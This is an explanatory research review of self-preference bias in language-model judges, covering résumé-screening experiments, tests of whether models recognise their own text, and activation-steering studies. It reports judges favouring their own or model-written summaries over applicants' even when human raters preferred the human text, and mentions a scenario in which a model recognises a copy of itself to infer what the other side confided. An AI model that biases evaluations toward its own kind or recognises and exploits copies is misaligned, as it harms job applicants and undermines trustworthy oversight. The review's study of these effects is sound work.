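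These results also don't show why the judges favour model text. One possible reason is a halo effect, in which pleasing prose improves the judge's view of the product it describes. Laurito and colleagues suggest that social prejudice may also play a part. Human writing sometimes carries marks of the writer's class, region or first language, and other research has found that models judge people less favourably for such marks. Model prose mostly lacks them, so a judge could favour it simply because some human text triggers this prejudice. The researchers suspect that both effects are at work, but their data can't separate them.

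Models also don't favour model text in every setting. Haverals and Martin gave their literary style test to both people and AI models. Without labels, the models chose the AI passage 49.5% of the time, against 55.3% for people. By the definition above, the bias is slightly negative, although the comparison is loose because the models judged passages by several generators and the people judged only GPT-4's. It may have mattered that the judges had a definite criterion, the fit between a passage and a named style, which they lack when asked to recommend one of two identical products.

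### Résumés

Laurito and colleagues describe two ways in which AI–AI bias could hurt people. If companies use models to screen offers and applications, anyone who can't or won't pay for a good AI writer is at a disadvantage, and those who do pay are paying only to avoid that disadvantage. The researchers call this a "gate tax". In a more speculative future, AI agents that do business on their own account might deal mainly with one another. In both cases the losses could build up, since someone who misses one opportunity has less money and fewer contacts when the next comes along.

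*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Xu, Li and Jiang, tested whether models prefer their own résumé summaries to those written by applicants. It used 2,245 résumés from 24 occupations, which people had posted on a résumé-building site before AI writing became common. For each résumé, nine models each wrote a new executive summary, the short paragraph at the top where applicants describe themselves. They worked from the rest of the résumé and had to write between 30 and 80 words, so that length would not decide the outcome. Each model then chose between its own summary and the applicant's, seeing only the two summaries in random order.

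The researchers' score is the share of choices that went to the judge's own summary minus the share that went to the human one, so 0 means no preference. GPT-4o chose its own summary 98.8% of the time and the applicant's 1.2% of the time, for a score of 97.6%.

To allow for quality, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts which summary wins. It includes measured features of the wording, such as length, tone, pronouns and the balance of verbs and adjectives, and measures of how closely the summary matches the rest of the résumé. A further coefficient, β, captures whatever advantage the judge's own summary still has. The adjusted score is

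e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β)

For GPT-4o, β is 2.305. That gives its own summary a 91% chance of winning and the human one 9%, for a score of 82%.

In a second test, the models didn't write a new summary but polished the applicant's own, with orders to keep every fact and add none. These are the scores from both tests:

| Judge | New summary | New summary, adjusted | Polished summary | Polished summary, adjusted |
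|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 81.9% | 79.2% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.3% | 78.9% | 92.9% | 68.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.9% | 78.0% | 79.2% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5% | 71.6% | 90.9% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.6% | 67.9% | 88.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.0% | 66.9% | 91.2% | 63.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0% | 28.0% | 50.2% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.1% | 11.6% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
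| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.2% | −1.4% | −11.0% | −5.9% |

The headline range of 67% to 82%, from the latest version of the paper, is the adjusted score of the first six models for new summaries. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026) gives the same figures. Xu and colleagues reported 68% to 88% in an earlier version and 68% to 92% in their conference abstract of October 2025. These scores are easy to mistake for shares. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), which reports that judges favour some models' applications whatever the candidate's quality, cites the 67–82% as the share of the time that judges chose their own résumés. Converted into shares, the adjusted scores mean that judges would choose their own summary 83% to 91% of the time.

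The figures for new summaries have a more serious weakness. The models had read the whole résumé, but the judges saw only the summaries. In one published example, the applicant wrote about a friendly attitude and a talent for solving network problems, while the models' summaries of the same résumé mention a degree, a second language and several earlier jobs. A judge looking for skills and experience would have good reason to choose the models' summaries, whoever wrote them. The regression can't fully correct for this, because its measures of wording and similarity don't record which qualifications a summary mentions. Its estimates of how much each feature affects GPT-4o's choices also depend on very few cases, since GPT-4o chose the human summary in only about 27 of 2,245 pairs.

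The polished summaries are the better test, since both texts are supposed to contain the same facts. The preference is smaller but still large. For the six bigger models, the adjusted scores range from 47% to 69%, so they would choose their own version 73% to 84% of the time when the measured features are equal. Some of the remaining preference may be justified, because polishing does improve the writing.

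Human judgments of quality would help to settle how much of this preference reflects better writing. Xu and colleagues hired 18 people online, three for each of six comparisons, and each person rated 30 pairs without knowing who or what had written them. In the three comparisons between a model's summary and the applicant's, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B always chose their own summary, even where the raters thought the human one was better. The researchers acknowledged in the earlier version of the paper that 30 pairs are few. Only the pairs in which people preferred the human summary matter here, and a judge that picks its own text 98% of the time would probably pick it in all of them.

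### Whose text the résumé judges preferred

Xu and colleagues call their result self-preference, but each judge compared the human summaries only with its own. A judge that favored all model writing equally would have produced the same scores. The researchers ran one test that can separate the two preferences, in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B chose between their own new summaries and one another's.

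DeepSeek-V3 chose its own summaries over GPT-4o's 64% of the time and over Llama's 84% of the time. GPT-4o chose its own over Llama's about 73% of the time, but preferred DeepSeek's to its own in about 70% of pairs. Llama showed little preference in either comparison. After the researchers adjusted for measured features, only DeepSeek still clearly favoured its own summaries, with self-preference scores of 12% and 15.5%, far below its 72% against human summaries. When they adjusted for quality using the human ratings instead, no model significantly preferred its own text, though the margins of error were very wide.

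The pattern is clearer in the polished summaries. DeepSeek chose its own version over GPT-4o's in 76% of pairs, and Llama did so in 80%. GPT-4o chose its own version only about a quarter of the time against either model. All three judges ranked GPT-4o's polished summaries last. Most of the preference the judges showed for their own summaries over human ones therefore looks like a preference for model-written summaries in general, though DeepSeek may also favor its own to some extent.

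Xu and colleagues warn that job applicants gain by using the same model as the employer. To estimate the gain, they simulated a shortlist 30 times for each of the 24 occupations. Each time, they entered five candidates twice, once with a human-written summary and once with one written by the model acting as judge. The judge picked four of the ten entries. If it had no preference, an average of two of the four would have human-written summaries. They report that candidates using the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the smallest advantage in fields such as the car industry and agriculture and the largest in sales and accounting.

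The phrase "more likely" seems wrong, because the chart behind these numbers shows the AI percentage minus the human percentage. If those are percentages of the four places, a 60-point difference means that AI summaries took four times as many places as human ones (3.2 against 0.8), and a 23-point difference means that they took about 2.5 places against 1.5. "More likely" would then understate the effect. However, the simulation used new summaries rather than polished ones, so the AI entries could again list qualifications that the human entries left out. It also included no summaries by other models, so it can't show that an applicant needs the employer's model. The head-to-head comparisons suggest that another strong model might do as well or better.

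The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they told the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text and to look only at quality. This lowered the adjusted score from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. In the other, they took a majority vote among the judge and the two smallest Llama models, which had shown little preference. This lowered all three scores to between 23% and 30%.

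The vote would weaken the main judge's preference for its own text even if the two small models guessed at random. They would agree with each other half the time, making the result random, and the main judge would decide the rest. If that judge picks its own text with probability p, the panel would pick it with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, which halves any preference, including a well-founded one for a better candidate. The reported reductions were somewhat larger, at 60% to 71%, so the small models may have contributed more than noise. But Xu and colleagues measured only how often the panel chose the AI's text, so an employer using it would need to check that it still recognises good applicants.

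## Whether models favour their own text because they recognise it

A model judge may pick its own summary over a person's because it recognises the summary as its own, or only because it favours the summary's style. Panickssery and colleagues tried to find out which in 2024, and most later work builds on their experiment.

They define self-recognition as a model's ability to distinguish its own outputs from text by people or other models. They use self-preference here in its loose sense, meaning that a model favours its own text for any reason. Neither definition assumes that the model has a self or any idea of one. "Own" means only that the same underlying model produced the text, usually in answer to a different prompt.

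Self-preference and self-recognition can occur separately. A model that favours short, plain sentences will probably also write them, so as a judge it will pick its own text even if it can't tell better than chance which text it wrote. Another model might always identify its own text by a phrase it overuses, yet rate that text no higher. A finding of self-preference is therefore no evidence of self-recognition, and the claim that recognition causes the preference needs a separate test.

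### News summaries by three models and by people

Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which come with human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small model Llama 2 7B wrote their own summaries, a single sentence for XSUM and three or four short highlights for CNN/DailyMail. The researchers adjusted the punctuation and capitals in the models' summaries to match the human ones.

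In the pairwise test, a model saw an article with two summaries, one of them its own. It had to answer "1" or "2" to one of two questions: which summary it preferred, or which it had written. The researchers looked at the probabilities behind the answer as well as the answer itself. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so the score for each pair was

score = p(own) / (p(own) + p(other))

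where p(own) is the probability of the number that points to the model's own summary. They averaged the score over both orders of the summaries. A model that can't recognise its own text, or doesn't prefer it, scores 0.5.

In the individual test, the model saw one summary at a time and either answered "yes" or "no" to whether it had written it, or rated it from 1 to 5. To make the results comparable, the researchers took the probability of "yes", or the rating, for the model's own summary and divided it by the sum of the values for that summary and the other one. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 2% for its own summary and 1% for a human one scores 0.67, although it would answer "no" to both.

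GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time. In the pairwise test, its average recognition scores were 0.67 on XSUM and 0.75 on CNN, and its preference scores were 0.71 and 0.91. GPT-3.5's recognition and preference scores were slightly above 0.5 on XSUM and slightly below 0.5 on CNN. All of Llama 2's scores were within 0.02 of 0.5.

Position bias makes the weaker models' scores hard to interpret. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed the model's answer in 25% of cases for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2, averaged over both questions and both datasets. On the CNN dataset, Llama 2 chose the same position in both orders for almost every pair, so its score of one half reflects only position bias.

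All three models distinguished their own summaries most easily from human ones. In the individual test on XSUM, GPT-4 scored 0.71 against human summaries and 0.53 against GPT-3.5's. Some of its apparent self-recognition may therefore be an ability to tell machine text from human text.

The researchers offer one indirect sign that the models' preference for their own summaries went beyond quality. If two models have the same taste, the shares they give their own summaries when judging them against the other's should add up to 1, however much better one of them writes. The actual sums were above 1, but position bias can also cause this. Suppose GPT-4's summary is better than Llama 2's in 90% of pairs, and GPT-4 judges every pair correctly while Llama 2 chooses only by position. GPT-4's share for its own summaries is then 0.9 and Llama 2's is 0.5, so the sum is 1.4 even though neither model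 favours its own text.

### Training a model to recognise itself

To see whether recognition affects preference, Panickssery and colleagues changed how well models recognised their own text. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries from 500 articles, each labelled to show which summary the model had written, and tested them on another 500 articles. They also fine-tuned the same models on tasks unrelated to authorship, such as picking the summary that was longer, had more vowels or was more readable.

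These are GPT-3.5's scores after training on CNN articles:

| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Its own summary, 10 examples | 0.649 | 0.627 | 0.587 | 0.487 |
| Its own summary, 500 examples | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| The more readable summary | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
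| The longer summary | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| The summary with more vowels | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| Always the first summary | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In every row the preference score is close to the recognition score, so the points lie along a line. The researchers' case that recognition causes preference has five parts:

1. Models can recognise their own text to some extent without training.
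2. Training that raises recognition also raises preference.
3. The training does not improve the model's summaries, so quality can't explain the rise.
4. Models trained on unrelated tasks fall on the same line, so the link is not a side effect of training for recognition.
5. When the summaries carry author labels, swapping the labels reverses the preference on one dataset.

They describe this as evidence for the causal claim but not proof, which they thought would need better tools for examining a model's internal workings.

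Both scores rise clearly for GPT-3.5 but much less clearly for Llama 2. The paper reports that both models reached over 90% recognition accuracy after 500 examples. But Llama 2's average scores after that training range from 0.45 to 0.79, and the lowest is on the dataset it was trained on.

Better summaries can't explain the rise in GPT-3.5's scores. When judges compared new summaries by the fine-tuned models with the originals, the new ones won 46% of the time. The test pairs also used summaries that the models had written before training, so the texts being scored stayed the same.

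Quality may still explain the link in untrained models. When asked which summary it wrote, a model that can't identify its own may choose the one it rates higher. Its answers about authorship and quality will then agree for a reason unrelated to recognition. Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings to check this against. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) re-ran the summary experiment with a stricter baseline and found no excess self-preference in GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

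A general gain in confidence does not fully explain why GPT-3.5 favoured its own summaries more after training. Training did make its verdicts depend less on the order of the summaries, which would make any existing preference show up more strongly. After training on XSUM, the share of XSUM pairs on which its preference changed with the order fell from 58% to 9%. But among the pairs on which it gave the same verdict in both orders, it chose its own summary 72% of the time before training and 94% after. On CNN, the same share rose from 31% to 99% after training on CNN. More confidence would have strengthened its original preference for other summaries on CNN, but that preference reversed.

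### What the unrelated tasks show

The evidence from models trained on unrelated tasks is the weakest part of the argument. After GPT-3.5 was trained to pick the longer summary, it scored 0.169 for recognising its own summaries on CNN. A model that couldn't tell the summaries apart would score 0.5, so GPT-3.5 distinguished them well but usually named the wrong one.

This is probably because it kept picking the longer summary whatever the question was, and its own summaries were usually shorter. Training on vowels gave almost the same scores, as expected, because longer texts have more vowels. Each model had learned a new habit that determined both answers, without becoming better or worse at recognising its own text.

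This suggests a simpler explanation for the whole line. The prompts for the two questions are nearly identical, with the same article, the same summaries and a request for "1" or "2". Training a model to choose by some feature on one question may teach it to choose by that feature on the other. Training it to pick its own summary would then directly raise its preference for that summary, without the model favouring the text because it recognises it.

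GPT-3.5's answers to individual pairs fit this explanation. Before training, the rank correlation between its recognition and preference scores on XSUM was 0.41, where 1 means that the two scores order the pairs identically. After only two training examples, the correlation was 0.69, although the recognition score had risen only from 0.54 to 0.63. After 500 examples, the correlation was 0.74. Llama 2's correlation instead fell from 0.73 to 0.58.

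Panickssery and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if a model recognises its own text by its wordiness, then training it on length changes the cue it uses, so length is not a rival explanation. That is a fair answer when length training improves recognition, but it doesn't work for a model that attributes most of its own summaries to someone else.

### Telling the judge who wrote what

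In the label test, which involved no training, the researchers added the supposed author's name in brackets after each summary and asked the model which summary it preferred. On XSUM, swapping the correct labels lowered GPT-4's score for its own summaries from 0.73 to 0.32 and GPT-3.5's from 0.61 to 0.46. Both models preferred the summary labelled with their own name, whoever had written it.

On CNN, swapping the names lowered GPT-4's score only from 0.94 to 0.89, so it still strongly preferred its own summaries even when they carried another author's name.

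Oddly, adding labels changed Llama 2's verdicts a great deal, but it hardly mattered whether the labels were correct. Llama 2 had shown no preference without labels. It scored 0.82 on XSUM and 0.97 on CNN with correct labels, and 0.83 and 0.97 with swapped labels.

The XSUM result shows that information about who wrote a text can change a judge's verdict. Later label experiments, such as the one by Chae and colleagues, found the same. In a blind test, a judge can only get this information by working out the author from the text. The label test therefore supports only the second half of the causal claim, that knowing the author leads a judge to favour the text.

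A later paper, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), compared how models ranked their own answers to medical questions with how outside judges ranked the same answers. When the models were not told who had written the answers, every model ranked its own more favourably than the outside judges did. Showing the names reduced this bias by about 8%. If the bias depended on recognition, and recognition from the text alone is imperfect, the names should have increased it. The paper concludes that the models have an affinity for their own kind of output, which need not involve recognising it.

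### Whether models recognise their own text at all

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, reject the first step of the argument. They had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, write stories, explanations and opinion pieces from 20 prompts. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. All ten models then judged the texts one at a time.

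The models correctly identified whether they had written a text 82.1% of the time for the short texts and 72.3% for the long ones. Each model had written only a tenth of the texts, so always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. When the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Most of the models never guessed that they had written a text themselves. GPT and Claude models wrote 40% of the texts but received 94.0% of the guesses for short texts and 97.7% for long ones. Some models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and they often linked good writing with GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini. Telling the models beforehand which ten models had written the texts hardly improved their guesses. Bai and colleagues conclude that self-recognition is probably not the main cause of self-preference,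 and suggest that judges respond to familiar patterns of style.

The 90% baseline makes the yes-or-no results look worse than they are. A model that recognised all of its own texts but also claimed 15% of everyone else's would be right only 86.5% of the time, which is below the baseline. Bai and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of its own texts that a model claims with the share of its claims that are correct. The model in this example would score about 60%, and one that always answered "yes" would score 18%. All ten real models scored below 30%, so their recognition was poor by this measure too.

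Picking an author from a list also requires a model to know its own name. GPT-5 at one point dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that did not exist yet. When asked who it was, GLM-4.5 answered "Claude" half the time. A model could in principle recognise that a text resembles its own writing and still choose the wrong name.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In the individual test by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 almost always answered "no" when asked whether it had written a summary, even when it had. The test still counted this as recognition because GPT-4 gave "yes" a somewhat higher probability for its own summaries than for others. Bai and colleagues recorded only the final answer, so a model that behaved this way would have failed their test. GPT-5 also seems to have avoided claiming authorship, since it explained one "no" by citing the risk of doing so without certainty.

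### Claiming the better text

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested up to 21 models to find out why earlier results disagreed. The models had written summaries, chat replies, answers to safety questions and code. They recognised their own text more often when they could compare it with another text than when they saw it alone. They also did better when both texts appeared in the user's message than when they appeared as the model's own earlier replies.

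How accurately models recognised their own text depended heavily on the relative strength of the two writers, measured by Elo ratings from Arena, a leaderboard based on votes by people. Models almost always identified their own text when the other text came from a much weaker model. Against stronger models they did worse than chance, which means they tended to pick the stronger model's text as their own. In the plain pairwise test, each 100 points of Elo advantage raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

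When the researchers asked which text was better instead of which was the model's own, the answers followed much the same pattern. Scores on one question accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in scores on the other, depending on the type of task. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding from an earlier test with security questions, in which models simply chose the answer they thought best.

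Quality did not fully explain the models' accuracy. At equal Elo ratings, 21 of 23 model set-ups still had an estimated accuracy above one half, and for 17 of them the margin of error excluded one half. St. Amand and colleagues take this as a sign that models do recognise their own text to some extent.

That is plausible, but self-preference could produce the same result. Even when human voters rate two models equally, each model may prefer its own style. If each says it wrote whichever text it prefers, it will be right more than half the time. Preference would then cause the apparent recognition, the reverse of what Panickssery and colleagues proposed.

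### Changing the text, and changing which text a model claims

Panickssery and colleagues suggested testing this more directly by disguising a model's text and seeing whether the model's preference for it weakened. Mahbub and Feng (2025) did this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using five models that answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their answers. They looked at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Judges that claimed the wrong answer as their own also tended to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63.

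The researchers then had another model replace two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. The judges recognised their explanations less often and chose their own wrong answers less often. Human raters found the altered explanations as good as the originals. The same changes also had much less effect on judges that had not written the text, so a loss of quality probably doesn't explain the result.

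Mahbub and Feng next had each judge paraphrase the other model's explanation, so that both explanations were in the judge's own style. They expected recognition and preference to fall further, but both rose. They suggest that once the style was the same, the judges went by content and chose the answer they agreed with. Agreement may also lead a judge to identify an answer as its own, in which case it would explain the rise in both recognition and preference. The synonym test can't show whether recognition causes the preference either, because the new words may have made the text less familiar to the judge as well as harder to recognise.

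In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that judges favoured their own code when they claimed it as theirs, but not when they didn't. The judges checked code against tests whose true results were known, and the researchers measured how often a judge wrongly passed its own failed code, relative to failed code by unrelated models. The ratio was 1.88 for code that the judge claimed and 0.72 for code that it had written but didn't claim. On a test of following instructions, the gap was small (1.16 against 1.09).

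Pombal and colleagues treat this as support for the recognition hypothesis. But a judge that mistakes bad code for good code may both pass it and claim it as its own. Ruling this out would also require splitting the other models' code by whether the judge claimed it. If judges are just as lenient towards code they wrongly claim, then their leniency depends on the claim, or whatever prompts it, rather than on who wrote the code.

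St. Amand and colleagues changed which text a model claims as its own. They first trained three small models to recognise their own text, then had them rank many models' answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a common benchmark. After training on pairs of chat replies, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by an average of 0.76 places and Qwen 3 30B by 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B mostly moved its own answers down.

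They then trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text as its own, after which it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Qwen, trained to claim text by the larger GPT-OSS 120B, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. A general improvement at telling styles apart would not explain why each model favoured the one whose text it had learned to claim.

Ranking many answers is also a different task from choosing "1" or "2", so the models must have learned more than a habit with that format. But they may only have learned to choose a certain style, and the effect was weaker when the training looked less like the ranking task. A useful control would be to teach GPT-OSS to pick Qwen's text under a neutral name, such as "author B". If it then ranked Qwen's answers just as high, the idea of having written them would not explain the effect.

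### Signals inside the model

Some researchers look for recognition in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had four small models summarise BBC articles in one or two sentences. They trained a simple classifier on each model's activations to tell that model's summaries from human-written ones. Given one summary of each kind, without the article, the classifier scored the model's own summary higher at least 98.6% of the time. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, did no better than chance without the article.

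The information is therefore present even in very short texts. But the classifier only had to tell machine text from human text. It also read the model's activations, so it shows that they contain this information but not whether the model uses it when judging quality.

Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, found that a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, could also report this kind of information when asked. When shown one-sentence summaries, it put the probability that it had written them at 0.85 to 0.88 for its own and close to zero for human ones. It was about as confident that it had written summaries by its base version, from before it was trained as an assistant, as it was for its own.

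It also failed to recognise some of its own text. G. had the model write summaries in the voice of various characters, then returned it to its normal voice and asked whether it had written them. It identified the librarian's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05. The model was recognising its usual style rather than the text it had actually produced.

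The more uncertain the model was about the next word in a character's text, compared with its uncertainty when playing that character, the less likely it was to claim the text. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the model found famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence very easy to predict and still said it hadn't written them.

A model's answers about authorship may also miss signals that affect it in other ways. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models trained as assistants become more certain of the next word when they are continuing their own text. When asked whether someone else inserted words into their reply, they use a separate mechanism that operates only just before they answer. A judge could therefore fail a test like Bai and colleagues' and still respond differently to its own text.

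*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that a model might recognise its output by checking it against its own earlier internal states. That could work within a single conversation, but a judge is usually given its text in a new one, where it has no record of having written it and can rely only on the wording. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for self-knowledge in models, accordingly describes self-recognition as "amnesic authorship attribution".

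Researchers can also change a model's activations and observe how its behaviour changes. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) found a direction in that model's activations that researchers can add to make the model claim it wrote a text, or subtract to make it deny this. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reduced self-preference using a direction computed from the difference between biased and unbiased verdicts. The bias fell both in blind tests and when the judge knew who wrote each text.

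Reducing self-preference in this way doesn't show what caused it. A more direct test would add the direction for authorship while asking the model only which text is better. If this made the model favour a text, and adding an unrelated direction of the same size did not, that would be much stronger evidence that recognition causes self-preference than the training experiments can give.

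## Whether models prefer text from the strongest models

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) found incidentally that models asked to identify their own text often pick the text they rate higher. If models also agree about which texts are better, that agreement is enough to explain why the best writer prefers its own text.

### Ten models and their security questions

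Davidson and colleagues tested whether a model can recognise a copy of itself. They worried about cases such as a lawsuit in which both sides use the same model as their lawyer. A model that recognised its copy could simulate the copy's next moves, or work out what the other side had told the copy in confidence. Outsiders usually can't inspect commercial models, so the researchers based their test on the security questions that companies use to check a customer's identity.

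The test had three stages:

1. Each of ten models wrote 500 questions whose answers should help it tell its own reply from another model's. The researchers removed duplicates and kept a random 300 from each model.
2. All ten models answered the questions without knowing what they were for. The researchers threw out answers that named a model or its developer.
3. Each model saw a question with two, three or five of the answers, always including its own, and had to pick the one it had written.

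The ten models were Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Command R+, all long since replaced. Each made more than 45,000 judgments. To control for length, the researchers collected one set of answers with no word limit, one with a limit of 100 words and one with a limit of 250. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and larger groups in 30 random orders.

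Many of the questions required an arbitrary choice, such as inventing an entity and giving it three powers. A model with information about its own habits could, in principle, recognize the choice it would make. Other questions tested a skill, such as writing a poem or counting the letter "e" in a sentence.

Picking from five answers is harder than picking from two, so the raw scores are not comparable. Davidson and colleagues assumed that a judge gives every answer a hidden score and picks the highest. Scores for other models' answers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score for the judge's own answer comes from the same distribution shifted by X, so X measures how far its own answer stands out. With two answers, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √2, and

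accuracy = Φ(X/√2)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. If X is 0, the judge is right half the time. If X is 0.5, it is right about 64% of the time with two answers, 48% with three and 33% with five, where guessing would give 50%, 33% and 20%.

The researchers reversed this calculation to convert every score to its two-answer equivalent. For many models the three converted scores were close, so the assumption was roughly correct. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B did better than the assumption implied when they had more answers to choose from, and GPT-4 and Mixtral did worse.

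### The order the models agreed on

None of the ten models recognised its own answers consistently. On a few questions, a model identified its own answer more than 90% of the time, but no more than five models exceeded 70% accuracy on any one question. The models did no better on questions they had written themselves.

Some models scored well below one half, the score expected from guessing, because they systematically chose other models' answers. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. Across the table, models tended to claim the stronger model's answer, whether or not it was their own. An experimenter who tested only Opus would have concluded that models recognise their own answers.

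This is a shared preference order, a ranking of generators on which different judges largely agree. It also appeared when the researchers used the same questions and answers, with word limits, but asked each model which answer it preferred. Some individual preferences got stronger, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

Individual judges were also consistent. The researchers took pairs of answers on which a judge always made the same choice, and compared its choices when it was shown two answers with its choices when it was shown three. Across the ten judges, 985 pairs kept their order and 18 reversed. When a judge's consistent choices implied another (A beats B and B beats C, so A should beat C), its choices among three answers agreed with the implied one in 113 cases and contradicted it in 4. These counts exclude pairs on which a judge was inconsistent, but a single scale from worse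 to better fits the rest well.

The figures for Opus and GPT-3.5 are also consistent with some self-preference. If the two judges had exactly the same taste, Opus's answers would beat GPT-3.5's equally often whichever model judged. They won 88% of the time when Opus judged and 70% when GPT-3.5 did. On the hidden-score scale, those rates correspond to leads of 1.66 and 0.74, which would fit a shared lead of 1.20 plus a bonus of 0.46 that each judge gives its own answer. As in the summary experiment, position bias could also explain the gap, if it decided 47% of GPT-3.5's choices and GPT-3.5 otherwise agreed with Opus.

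Davidson and colleagues note that their results differ from those of Panickssery and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 favoured its own summaries. They suggest that the difference could come from the task, the short and structured texts, the smaller set of models or different model versions. The two results could also be consistent if models share a preference for text from the strongest models. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models in the summary experiment, and strong position bias would have hidden any preference the other two had for its summaries.

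The order faded when the researchers showed judges answers to different questions, without the questions. Many models then chose their own answers about half the time, most noticeably Llama 3 8B. This suggests that the judges had been comparing how well two answers did the same job, since a general liking for a certain polished style should have preserved the order. However, a judge shown two unrelated texts may also choose by position, which would move its scores towards one half too.

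### Why "own" might come to mean "best"

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant partly by preference training. People or other models compare alternative answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they like, and the assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Davidson and colleagues conjecture that this training leads a model to treat the best answer as its own. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

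1. Preference training repeatedly rewards a model for the answers closest to some ideal.
2. Recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, so a model may give a high score to answers it would hardly ever produce.
3. Since the model's aim is to write high-scoring answers, any such answer looks like one it would have written.
4. When asked which answer is its own, it therefore picks the one that scores highest.

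This would apply most to weak models, which probably have the widest gap between what they can recognise and what they can write. It would explain why one model claims answers better than its own, but not why ten models from different companies agree about which answers are better. The researchers' second conjecture is that models from different companies learn similar rewards because developers collect ratings from large groups of people, and large groups probably like similar things.

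Neither conjecture was tested, and the first may assume more than is needed to explain the data. A model with no usable information about who wrote a text still has to answer, and it could easily fall back on quality. Some of the models that Bai and colleagues tested reasoned this way. If quality is only a fallback, a reliable clue about authorship should override it.

Some answers did contain such clues. Llama 3 70B tended to open by complimenting the user or expressing excitement, and Claude 3 Opus often began with a soft refusal, saying that as an AI it could not do the task, and then did it anyway. These are the shares of the time that seven of the models picked their own answers, for answers of up to 100 words:

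| Model | No preamble or refusal | Preamble | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 67% | 80% | 88% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 62% | 82% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 65% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 52% | 62% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43% | 41% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41% | 37% | 42% |
| Command R+ | 37% | 36% | 39% |

The clues helped Llama 3 70B and Opus a lot, as the fallback explanation predicts, but did not help the bottom three models. Perhaps those models' answers were less distinctive. The researchers compared the answers numerically and found that answers from models in the lower half were mostly much more alike than answers from models in the upper half. Distinctive answers might be easier to recognise, but that can't explain why a model would prefer another model's answer 70% of the time.

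Comparing the same models before and after preference training would test the first conjecture. Newer experiments have checked whether the models' shared ranking is close to the one human raters would give, as the second conjecture predicts.

### Were the favoured models really the strongest?

"Strongest" is the researchers' interpretation. They observed that the order resembled public leaderboards such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They did not measure how good the answers were, and in their limitations they call the link to strength a conjecture.

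GPT-4 was the clear exception to the resemblance. It was among the best models of its time, yet it chose its own answers only 52% of the time when they were short and had no preamble or refusal, about as often as the far smaller Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 70B chose its own answers more often than Opus or GPT-4 did, though few people would have called it the strongest of the ten models. These figures don't suggest that self-preference closely follows ability, though how often a model picks its own answers is only a rough guide to how much others like them.

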